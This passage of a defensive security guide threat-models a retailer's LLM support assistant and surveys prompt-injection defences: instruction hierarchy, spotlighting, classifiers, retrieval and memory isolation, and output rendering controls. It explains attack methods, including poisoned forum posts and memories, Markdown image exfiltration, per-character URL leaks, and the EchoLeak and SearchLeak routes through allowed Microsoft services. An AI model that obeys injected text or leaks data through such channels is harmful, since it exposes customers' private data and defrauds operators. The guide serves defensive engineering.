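Outsiders can write three kinds of text that reach the context, so the retailer has three sources: email, forum posts and order notes. To list the sinks, it asks what its software does with the model's output. The answer is again three: it pays refunds, sends email and displays drafts on the staff web page. Each source can influence each sink, which makes nine paths:

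| | Refund | Outgoing email | Staff web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | The sender gets money that he is not owed | The sender receives another customer's order details | The draft contains code that runs in a staff member's browser |
| **Forum post** | Someone else's complaint triggers a refund on the author's order | The author receives the details of whichever customer is writing | The draft directs staff to a fake login page |
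| **Order note** | A harmless email leads the assistant to a note that triggers the refund | The note causes a reply that contains other people's orders | The draft misleads staff about what the customer bought |

The order lookup is not listed as a sink because it changes nothing outside the system, but it affects how much harm some of the paths can do because it determines which private data can reach the context. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a post for the security company NCC Group, recommends treating every internal service that the model can call, which here includes the lookup, as if it were open to the public.

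### Finding a set of checks that cuts every path

All nine paths pass through the model. A set of points that includes at least one point on every path is called a cut, and the retailer wants the cheapest cut on which it can rely:

minimise the total cost of the points in *C*, so that every path from a source to a sink contains a point in *C*

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a game called Cut-The-Rope, in which an attacker moves along paths towards a target while a defender chooses which points to guard. It proves that the defender's best strategy is to guard a smallest possible cut, meaning a smallest set of points that blocks every path to the target.

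In the support assistant, the model is the smallest cut because it lies on all nine paths. But a model that might produce any output cannot serve as a check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agent systems in general: "Not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable." In the attack it studies, one reliable authorisation gate outside the model blocks every route. Without that gate, or an equally reliable control elsewhere on the shared part of the attack, the defender must combine two or three separate controls.

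*PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tools, builds this restriction into the calculation by giving infinite weight to any link that software cannot enforce, which keeps the link out of the minimum cut. If that link leads into a tool request, the cut moves to the link between the request and the tool. If software cannot enforce that link either, the system refuses to act.

Suppose the retailer gives the model an infinite cost in the same way. The retailer then has to break each of the nine pairings at the source or at the sink. If it leaves one source unchecked, that source can still reach all three sinks, so all three sinks need checks. A complete cut must therefore include either every source or every sink. Checking only some of each can require more checks and still leave a path open. For instance, if the retailer checks emails, forum posts, refunds and outgoing email, it has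 built four checks, but order notes can still reach the staff web page.

There are three sources and three sinks, so counting them doesn't settle which side to protect, and the theorem about Cut-The-Rope doesn't specify which of several smallest cuts to choose. The count also depends on how finely the engineer draws the diagram. All the sources enter through the one program that assembles the context, so a filter there would count as one point instead of three. The choice should depend on how hard each check's job is.

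An input filter has to recognise every hostile text an attacker might write, however he words it. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which has no telltale phrase to search for. Customers with genuine complaints also ask for money, often urgently, so the filter would have to distinguish "my kettle arrived broken, please refund me" from the same words sent by someone whose kettle is fine. Zhou and colleagues cite two independent studies in which attackers adapted to each defence. In one, they got past all eight defences tested, each more than half the time. In the other, they got past all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time.

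A check at the refund tool can be much simpler than the input filter, which has to handle whatever an attacker writes. The check only needs to recognise the refunds that the retailer permits, which are those of up to $50 on an order that belongs to this customer and has not already had a refund. The software can look up each of these facts, and the wording of the email doesn't affect the result.

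This advantage is smaller for outgoing email, because software cannot easily tell whether a paragraph of free text is acceptable. It can require that every reply go to the address on the order record. This stops a forum post from causing the model to email a customer's details to a stranger, and if the sender's address is forged, the reply goes to the real customer. It does not help when an attacker writes from their own address and asks for somebody else's order, since the attacker is then the permitted recipient. The most useful check for this sink is therefore earlier on the path, at the order lookup. The retailer should limit the lookup to the sender's own orders, so that the model has no other customer's record to reveal.

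Sink checks also cannot detect when a model fails to act. nccdavid gives the example of a model that has to shut down a factory when conditions become dangerous. A faulty model might never give the order, so nccdavid recommends separate software that triggers a shutdown under conditions already known to be dangerous. Similarly, if a forum post makes the support assistant ignore complaints about a product, the refund checks will find nothing wrong, because no refund reaches them. The retailer's software could send staff any email that goes unanswered for a day.

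Larger systems may have too many paths to trace by hand. When engineers need to separate every source from every sink, the standard max-flow/min-cut method efficiently finds the cut with the lowest total weight. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) considers a harder version, in which engineers choose points that interrupt every dangerous chain with the least harm to usability. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly, and the list of chains may be infinite. As a compromise, the paper assigns a fixed checkpoint to each class of content. For example, untrusted text may enter an agent's memory store, but the agent loads it automatically only after it passes a check.

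### Ranking the sinks

Checking all three sinks would cut every path, but the retailer still has to decide which check to build first. It can base that decision on the worst loss at each sink, whether it can reverse that loss, and who can write to the sources that reach the sink. Some teams instead use DREAD, which *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) mentions alongside STRIDE. DREAD rates a threat by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. An engineer who assumes that the attack will succeed learns little from exploitability or discoverability, but damage and the number of people affected still matter.

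| Sink | Worst loss before further checks | Can the retailer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing email | Details of all 20,000 orders, or any message sent in the retailer's name | No |
| Refund | $1 million, at $50 on each order | Partly, if it can recover payments |
| Staff web page | Whatever the staff member's account can do | Depends on the action |

Comparing the sources that reach each sink doesn't help rank these sinks, because all three sources feed the same context and every sink is therefore exposed to email, the most open of them. The comparison would matter if the retailer split the work, for example by handling refunds in a model call that never receives forum posts. That would remove the path from forum posts to refunds, one of the nine, without needing a check.

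If the software limits the assistant to the sender's own orders, the danger shifts from emails towards forum posts. A hostile email can then reach only the orders of the person who sent it, but a hostile forum post still takes effect in other people's conversations, with access to their orders, and one post can do this many times. To leave a hostile order note, an attacker has to pay for an order and leave a payment record, which may discourage some attackers.

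On these criteria, outgoing email should probably come first, because the retailer cannot recall a message and the loss could affect every customer. The refund tool comes second, although the retailer might protect it sooner because a check on who owns the order is simple to add. The staff web page comes third only if staff accounts have limited permissions. If staff can issue refunds of any size or download the customer list, code running in one employee's browser could do more damage than the assistant's own tools, so the page should come first.

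### Common mistakes

The simplest mistake is to draw a diagram with no trust boundaries. The document store then appears as one box that belongs to the retailer, and the forum posts aren't shown separately. Drawing a single boundary around the whole store is little better, because it labels the posts as trusted.

Engineers can also forget a source. Here they are most likely to forget the order note, because it comes from the retailer's own database. If the retailer filtered only emails and forum posts, three of the nine paths would stay open, but checks at all three sinks would cover those paths even if engineers forgot the note. When a design relies on sink checks, forgetting a sink is the more serious error. If a developer adds a tool for sending text messages without a check, all three sources can reach it. Sinks are usually easier to list than sources because most of them need code and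 credentials that the retailer supplies, but some are less obvious, such as a web page that loads images from outside addresses.

Another mistake is to count an instruction to the model as a check. A diagram might show a control between the model and the refund tool when the control is just a sentence in the system prompt about refunding only genuine customers. The diagram would show this control blocking three paths, but in the worst case the model ignores the instruction and all three stay open.

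Diagrams also go out of date as developers add tools. Jedrzejewski and colleagues argue that existing threat-modelling tools need a lot of manual work and do not cover threats specific to LLMs. They want an LLM to read the design documents and regenerate the threat model automatically whenever the architecture changes, with people reviewing the result. Their tool is at an early stage. In a first trial, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo's reply to a vague request was a question about whether to analyse the whole system or one component, and it did not make clear which method would be used. For now, the retailer would do better to require an updated diagram before anyone connects a new tool.

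Finally, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that listing threats without analysing countermeasures "produces a list nobody can act on". For each of its nine paths, the retailer should be able to name the check that blocks it or the person who agreed to leave it open.

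## Securing what goes in: prompts, retrieved documents and memory

Checks on refunds, outgoing email and the staff web page could block all nine paths through the support assistant without inspecting any of its input. The retailer still has reasons to control what enters the context, because the input affects how often attacks reach those checks, and the model cannot leak a stored document it never receives. The retailer can trust its own developers more than its customers, and its customers' emails are at least easier to trace than a stranger's forum post. If the assistant has a memory, it also reads notes saved from earlier conversations.

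### What developers write

The wording of a system prompt can help an attacker, even though developers write it and it should be the most trustworthy text in the context. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that had to follow or block the links in each message. Every model judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails with a prompt that put security first, and 97% with one that put efficiency first.

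One of the more successful prompts instructed the model to compare the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @) with the domain in the link, and to treat a match as a sign that the email was genuine. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked only 3.8% of the genuine ones. But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. Litvak's collection included 73 such emails. With the domain-matching prompt, the models caught an average of 84.6% of the other phishing emails but only 43.1% of those with matching domains. With a minimal prompt that had no such rule, they caught 81.2% of the emails with matching domains.

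The models failed mostly because they followed the rule. In 98% of the longer replies that approved one of these emails, the reasoning was consistent with the rule. A revised prompt allowed the models to block a suspicious email even when the domains matched. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected 76.7% of the 73 emails, up from 30.1%, and blocked 8.2% of genuine emails, but Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of genuine emails. The original 3.8% also depended heavily on the test set, where the domains matched in 98.4% of genuine emails. When Litvak tried the domain-matching prompt on 100 genuine emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them.

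The retailer would make a similar mistake if it told the assistant to trust any customer who quotes a valid order number, because a fraudster who has placed one order has a valid number. Litvak argues that models need facts from outside the email, such as the age of a domain. The retailer's software can already get an equivalent fact by looking up whether the order belongs to the sender.

Developers should also keep passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt, because it is present in every conversation, including an attacker's. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise treating the system prompt as configuration that an attacker may recover.

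### Ranking instructions by who wrote them

A customer's email often contains legitimate instructions, so the assistant cannot ignore every instruction in it. The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of roles that developers train a model to apply when instructions conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that many attacks worked because models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools.

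Wallace and colleagues trained the model on two situations. When instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would if given the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused more harmless requests on two tests made of borderline cases. The researchers still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

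Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule as a calculation. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Going from the highest role to the lowest,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set contains any response; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose the retailer's system prompt forbids the model from promising a delivery date. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should reply in French without promising a date. If the customer demands that it promise a date, it can't follow both and should disregard the demand.

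The rule only resolves conflicts, and an attacker's request might not conflict with anything. If the system prompt allows refunds of up to $50, a model could apply the rule exactly and still obey a forum post that asks for a $30 refund on its author's order. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to ignore every instruction it found in web pages or tool results. The retailer can use its system prompt to tell the model to do the same with forum posts, so that any request in a post conflicts with the system prompt.

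Such a rule is harder to write for assistants that have to act on what they read. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that a tool returns. The same email can be plain data or imply an instruction, depending on the messages around it.

Later training has reduced the failures but not eliminated them. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that revised each attack after testing it on the current version. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted their attempts, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed more than one time in ten. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

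Other papers point to weaknesses in the hierarchy itself. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give a user's request too much weight relative to the system message. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), developers fix the role labels during training, so an application has only a few levels of trust. The retailer would need more levels, because an order record and the customer's checkout note arrive in the same tool result. High scores on hierarchy tests also may not carry over to agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test, IHEval, supplied ready-made tool calls and results instead of letting the model choose its own calls.

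The hierarchy also depends on the application to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which text inside a tool result imitates the format of a more privileged message. These attacks show that the labels influence the model's decisions. The retailer should therefore remove anything resembling a control token from outside text and never paste a forum post into the system message.

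A "user" label is reliable only if software has checked who the user is. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security hijacked Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by faking a user's click. The extension did not check that the click was real, so another extension could make it read the user's Gmail. The equivalent for the retailer is an email with a forged sender address.

### Marking untrusted text

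Spotlighting is a way of changing untrusted text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions:

- **Delimiting** places a marker before and after the text, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing between the markers.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with an unusual character, so that "my kettle arrived broken" becomes "my^kettle^arrived^broken".
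- **Encoding** rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

Hines and colleagues used 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to abandon its task and reply with a keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the attack succeeded more than half the time. Delimiters roughly halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, so they recommended it only for stronger models such as GPT-4. They advised against delimiters because an attacker who learned the system prompt could insert markers of their own.

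These tests used a fixed attack, but an attacker can also revise an attack in response to the particular defence, which makes it adaptive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested spotlighting against both kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human contestants found another 265 successful attacks.

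The comparison is not entirely fair to spotlighting, because *RAISED* (2026) describes AgentDojo's implementation as the delimiting version, which Hines and colleagues had advised against. But a common technique in the successful attacks was to present the harmful action as a step that the user's task required. This doesn't depend on the model mistaking where the document ends, so clearer marking may not help much.

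Google's tests give another reason for caution about the early results. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's version inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The tests showed that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. An attack written as an ordinary business request may contain no such phrase.

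### Wrapping text in a mock tool call

Tool results have the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, so a developer might try to make untrusted text safer by presenting it as a tool result. The developer writes a tool call into the conversation as if the model had made it, then supplies the untrusted text as the result. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this method in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expecting it to make models harder to manipulate.

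Seven models acted as judges in three tasks. In the first, they decided whether an answer to a school maths problem was correct. In the second, they rated a reply from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeded if it scored at least 5. In the third, they chose the better of two replies, and an attack succeeded if the judge preferred it to a genuine reply from another model.

Gros and Gleave compared five ways of arranging the prompt. One put everything in a single user message, another moved the judge's instructions to the system message, and a third also wrapped the untrusted text in a mock tool call. The last two added warnings about manipulation, one without the wrapping and one with it.

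For each combination of model, task and arrangement, three other models wrote attacks. Each revised its text over seven rounds, using the results on 20 questions, and repeated the whole search six times. Gros and Gleave then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. An attacker had to use the same text for every question, so it could not tailor its claims to the problem. The maths task gave the clearest results:

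| Model | One user message | Instructions in system message | Mock tool call | System message with warning | Mock tool call with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
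| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8b | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

The percentages are average attack success rates, so lower is better. Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between prompts with and without the wrapping. Attack success was clearly higher with the wrapping in 29 comparisons and clearly lower in one, for Gemma on the maths task when both prompts carried warnings. The other 30 showed no clear difference.

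The effect of wrapping depended on the task. On maths, wrapping was worse in 17 of the 21 comparisons. In the scoring task it made little difference for most models, but that result depended partly on the software taking the first score in the judge's reply. An attack could therefore succeed by getting the judge to repeat a high score before giving its real verdict. When Gros and Gleave reran the task using the last score, wrapping was worse in 11 of 18 comparisons. Attacks rarely succeeded in the task with two replies, perhaps because the attacker did not know whether its reply would come first or second. Wrapping still raised their success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14% to 53%.

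A warning in the system message sometimes helped a lot, as with GPT-5.4 on maths, but not reliably. Across all tasks, warnings clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3.

Gros and Gleave suspect that training explains the result. Tools usually return accurate information, so a model may learn to rely on a tool's facts even while it ranks the tool's instructions low. Many of the successful attacks on the maths task included a claim that the answer had already been verified. The retailer could face the same problem if a checkout note said the warehouse had confirmed damage. The hierarchy wouldn't help because the note would contain no instruction to overrule, and the model might still pay because of it.

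The models in this experiment only judged text, so it does not measure whether wrapping prevents harmful tool calls. Most of them also ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the wrapped maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell from 97% to 27%. An earlier test found a success rate of only 1% when GPT-4o-mini received untrusted text through a dummy tool, but it used a simple attack that did not adapt. The retailer should therefore compare arrangements on the model it uses rather than assume that a tool label makes text safer.

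### Input classifiers

An input classifier is a separate model that labels incoming text as hostile or harmless before the main model receives it. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks text. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless messages.

Litvak's results show how steep this trade-off can be when an LLM classifies the emails. Averaged over 11 models, a prompt that put security first missed 7% of phishing emails and blocked 57% of genuine ones, while a prompt that put efficiency first missed 55% and blocked 26%.

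Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden, because most customers are honest. If *b* is the share of emails that are hostile, *r* the share of hostile emails that the classifier catches and *f* the share of genuine emails that it blocks, then

share of blocked emails that are hostile = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 emails a day and five are hostile. In the phishing test, GPT-4o-mini at its best caught 93.7% of hostile emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine ones. A classifier with those rates would block about five hostile emails and 38 genuine ones a day, so only about 11% of the emails it blocked would be hostile. The retailer should therefore send blocked emails to staff instead of rejecting them, so that a false alarm delays a customer's refund rather than denying it.

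Attackers can also adapt to a classifier. Nasr and colleagues attacked four commercial or published detectors with a program that used each detector's confidence score to revise the text. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also block more genuine messages. The retailer's attackers would not normally see the scores, so they might succeed less often. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up much of what a shop receives.

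### Who can write to the document store, and who may read it

An email classifier doesn't screen text that is already in the document store. Poisoning a store means adding text that later searches will return. Poisoning training data is a different attack, which changes the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish public sources such as wikis and forums, which outsiders can poison, from closed collections, which an attacker usually needs inside access to poison. The retailer keeps text from both kinds of source in a single store.

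A poisoned document takes effect only if a search returns it, and the attacker can influence this through his choice of words. Retrievers often compare a question with each passage by cosine similarity, which is high when their embeddings point in similar directions:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about a cracked kettle lid has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the returns policy has (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.80. A forum post that copies the wording of a typical complaint might have (0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.96 and ranks it above the policy. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true. The attacker only has to outrank the retailer's pages on the question he expects customers to ask.

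Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers. By contrast, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack that worked only after an agent had stored the same text hundreds of times. Software could prevent this attack by removing duplicates.

A single document that enters the model's context repeatedly can do a lot of damage, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a hostile post appeared in 300 independent conversations and had a 0.5% chance of success in each, the chance of at least one success would be about 78%.

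Retrieval can also expose documents that the user isn't allowed to read. Suppose one of the retailer's 4,800 staff pages is an internal guide to detecting refund fraud. If the assistant searches with the retailer's permissions instead of the customer's, a customer who asks why a refund failed could bring that guide into the context. The model might then quote it in answering the question, without any injection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to insecure direct object reference, an old flaw in which a website returns any record a visitor names without checking that the visitor is allowed to see it.

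Telling the model to keep the guide confidential would leave the decision to the model. Software should instead restrict the search to pages that the requesting customer may read:

passages(*q*, *u*) = the *k* pages most similar to *q* among those that user *u* may read

The software has to check permissions before the retrieved passages enter the context, since in the worst case the model may reveal anything it has received. It has to check the customer's permissions, not the assistant's, or the assistant could retrieve documents the customer isn't allowed to see (the "confused deputy" problem). If an administrator withdraws a permission, the next search should respect the change, so the software should not rely on an old copy of the permissions in the search index.

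### Separating the forum posts from the staff pages

The retailer could move the 200 customer-written posts into a separate data store and search only the 4,800 staff pages when it answers email. This would remove all three paths that start from forum posts. The protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour as long as none of the assistant's tools can search the forum. If the retailer only labelled the posts and kept them in the same search, all three paths would remain, because the model might ignore the labels.

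The other six paths, which start from emails and order notes, would remain. Outside text could also get back into the staff pages if an employee copied a customer's post into a help page or an attacker stole an employee's password. The software should record each page's author from the account that saved it, not from anything in the text, and require a review before a customer's words enter the staff store.

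The separation has a drawback, because a forum post may be the only page that mentions a fault with the kettle's lid. The retailer could recover some of this information with a second model call that reads the posts but has no tools and receives no customer data. Software would accept only one of three answers from this call: "known fault", "no known fault" or "unclear". A hostile post might still affect which answer comes back, but it could not pass any other text to the assistant. Since it could make an imaginary fault look real, the retailer should not decide a refund on this answer alone.

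### Memory

Suppose the retailer later lets the assistant save notes for future conversations. The model's output in one conversation then becomes part of its input in another. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that exploit this, models a series of sessions that share an initially empty memory. An attacker changes a tool result in one session but does not change the system prompt, the users' requests or any later tool result. If the agent saves something based on the altered text, the attack can continue into later sessions through the memory.

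A hostile forum post might lead an assistant to note on Monday that the returns department has a new email address. On Friday, the assistant could retrieve the note and send another customer's details to that address, even if the post had been deleted on Tuesday. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could plant false memories of this kind in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Prompt-based defences worked inconsistently across models and against adaptive attacks.

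Estimates of how often memory poisoning attacks succeed depend on what the attacker can do. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the designers of the MINJA attack claimed that it planted their text over 95% of the time and achieved their goal over 70% of the time on most datasets, but they tested it largely in idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* similarly criticises earlier studies for assuming access to the memory store or the victim's account.

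*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that four published attacks, tested on eight models without a defence, succeeded 38.2% of the time. In a separate set of scenarios, the success rate stayed between 51% and 61% whether the attacker's text was used immediately or after up to eight other sessions, so an operator could not rely on poisoned memories becoming less effective over time.

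The defence in that study records each item's origin, or provenance, when the agent saves it, and the item keeps that record however the model later uses it. A value from an untrusted source cannot determine a consequential action, such as where to send data, unless a separate step has raised its authority. With this defence, none of 1,152 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed as many harmless tasks as before (264 of 384). When the researchers removed the link to an item's origin, the attacks worked again.

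Inspecting a note's content was much less effective in the same tests. In one attack meant to send data to an outside address, a model that judged the content still let 43.8% of attempts through. *MemPoison* (2026) also found that existing defences that act when an agent saves a memory become much weaker against less direct attacks. Some of these attacks combine several entries, and others stay dormant until a particular context triggers them. An entry of either kind may look harmless when saved, but software can still record where it came from.

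Provenance is only useful if it survives summarising. When a model writes a note after reading several texts, any of them could have influenced it, so the note should be trusted no more than the least trustworthy of them:

trust(note) = the lowest trust level of any text in the context

Under this rule, nearly everything in the support assistant's memory would have a low trust level, because almost every conversation includes a customer's email. The label should therefore also identify the customer, and software should retrieve the note only in that customer's later conversations. A dishonest customer could then poison only his own conversations. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes a less restrictive design that keeps untrusted memories retrievable but blocks sensitive actions based on them. This requires software to track the labels as far as the tool call.

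The retailer should also consider how much the assistant needs to remember. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities to attack. An assistant that mostly handles one-off complaints may gain little from free-text notes about them.

### What input measures can guarantee

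Under the worst-case assumption, the instruction hierarchy, spotlighting and classifiers offer no guarantee against an attack that gets into the context, but they can still reduce losses that the retailer has agreed to bear. With an improvement like the one Guo and colleagues measured against human attackers, the retailer would lose about a third as much to the same number of attempts.

Excluding text from the context is more reliable. The model cannot quote the fraud guide if software never supplies it, and a forum post cannot influence a refund if it stays out of the context. Permission checks, separate data stores and separate memories for each customer all keep text out in this way, whichever model the retailer uses.

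The retailer cannot exclude the customer's email, because the assistant exists to answer it, but it can control whose text and data appear together. Suppose the retailer verifies each sender, keeps out the forum posts and other customers' notes, and limits the order lookup to the sender's own orders. Then all the outside text in a conversation would normally come from the customer whose data is at stake. That customer could still try to get an undeserved refund or mislead the staff who read the draft, but could not reach anyone else's orders through the assistant, and strangers' posts could not interfere with the customer's own orders.

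## Securing the responses that come out

Even if the context contains only one customer's text and data, the model's reply passes through several programs before anyone reads it. The staff web page renders it as formatted content on a screen. Other software may store the reply or extract values from it. Each of these programs can act on what the text contains.

### How displaying text can send data

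Models often write in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Markdown can include an image by giving its address, and a browser automatically requests the image from that address when it displays the reply. If the address ends in a customer's order number, the server's owner can read the number in the server's log, even if no image comes back. Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration and describes it as a common way to steal data through chatbots with access to private information.

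If a hostile forum post reaches the support assistant's context along with a customer's order record, the attacker can steal the customer's details without using the email tool. Instructions in the post can cause the model to draft a reply with an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains those details. When a staff member opens the draft to check it, loading the image sends the details to the attacker.

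### What each control guarantees

Plain-text rendering gives the strongest guarantee. The page tells the browser to show every character of the model's output and to treat none of them as formatting, so an image written in Markdown appears as punctuation and an address. If requests(*o*) is the set of network requests the browser makes in order to display output *o*, then for any two outputs

requests(*o*₁) = requests(*o*₂)

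Therefore, even an attacker who controls every word of the output learns nothing when it is displayed. The reader loses bold type and clickable links, but a draft email usually doesn't need them.

Escaping extends this idea to other programs by replacing characters that have a special meaning to the receiving program. In HTML, the language of web pages, the character `<` begins a formatting instruction, so the software replaces it with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an ordinary bracket. HTML escaping doesn't protect a spreadsheet, which may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The software should therefore escape text when passing it to each program, because the dangerous characters differ between programs.

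Engineers can overlook a program that runs inside another. The Hacker News' *Bing Images Flaws Let Crafted SVGs Run Commands as SYSTEM* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW ran commands on the servers behind Microsoft's image search. XBOW submitted a picture in SVG, a text-based format, and a conversion tool on the servers passed part of the text to the operating system as a command. A language model that draws charts in SVG could send its output to the same kind of converter, although no language model was involved in this case.

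A strict schema describes the fields an output may contain and the values each field may hold, and software rejects anything that doesn't match. The schema for the separate model call that reads forum posts permits only three answers about a known fault, which excludes an address or a sentence. The guarantee is much weaker for a field that holds free text. A schema might limit a reply to 2,000 characters, but the reply could still include a false promise or another customer's name.

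If a page needs links or images, software can check each address against an allow-list, a list of permitted destinations. It should first interpret the output the same way the page will, then rebuild the reply from the permitted parts. A filter that only searches for suspicious patterns may miss an image written in an unusual way. Google is stricter about images. According to a Google statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx, Gemini's software identifies external image addresses and does not render them. Blocking images does not stop a reader from clicking a link.

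An allow-list should name destinations that the attacker cannot observe, not just addresses that the model cannot alter. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, which supplied a ready-made address for each letter, each digit and the space, so that the order of the requests spelled out the stolen data. With 37 such addresses, a sequence of three requests can distinguish 37³ = 50,653 possibilities, more than enough to identify any of the retailer's 20,000 orders.

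A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to tell the browser which hosts (named servers) the page may load images, scripts and other content from. The browser enforces the policy separately, so it still works if the software that cleans the reply misses an image. But it covers only requests the browser makes for that page, and a rule about images does not stop a reader from following a link. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* suggests starting in report-only mode, in which the browser reports what the policy would have blocked. It also warns that terminals, link previews and ticketing systems may fetch addresses on their own.

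### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had several of these controls when researchers first got data out of it. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats, so it can access far more private data than the support assistant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email from outside the company. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. The attacker only had to wait for Copilot to retrieve it while answering a question. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers divided a long email into sections on common office subjects.

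Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot then wrote private data into an image URL. A filter was supposed to remove external links and images, but it did not recognise every way of writing them in Markdown.

The content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it permitted more than 25 other destinations, most of them Microsoft's own. One was a service in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, that would fetch any address included in a request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker. A similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

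SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Aim Security, the company behind the research, told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and published the details in June, after the flaw was fixed. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the wild.

The next attack, described in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), needed an employee to click one link. The link led to Microsoft's own website and contained the attacker's text in the part of the address meant for a search query. Copilot treated the text as instructions, searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

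Microsoft's software was supposed to make the browser show any HTML in the reply as plain text, but did so only after the reply was complete. Copilot's replies appear piece by piece, so by then the browser had already rendered the image and sent the request. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When given a picture's address, Bing's image search fetches the picture using its own servers, so it delivered the data to the attacker.

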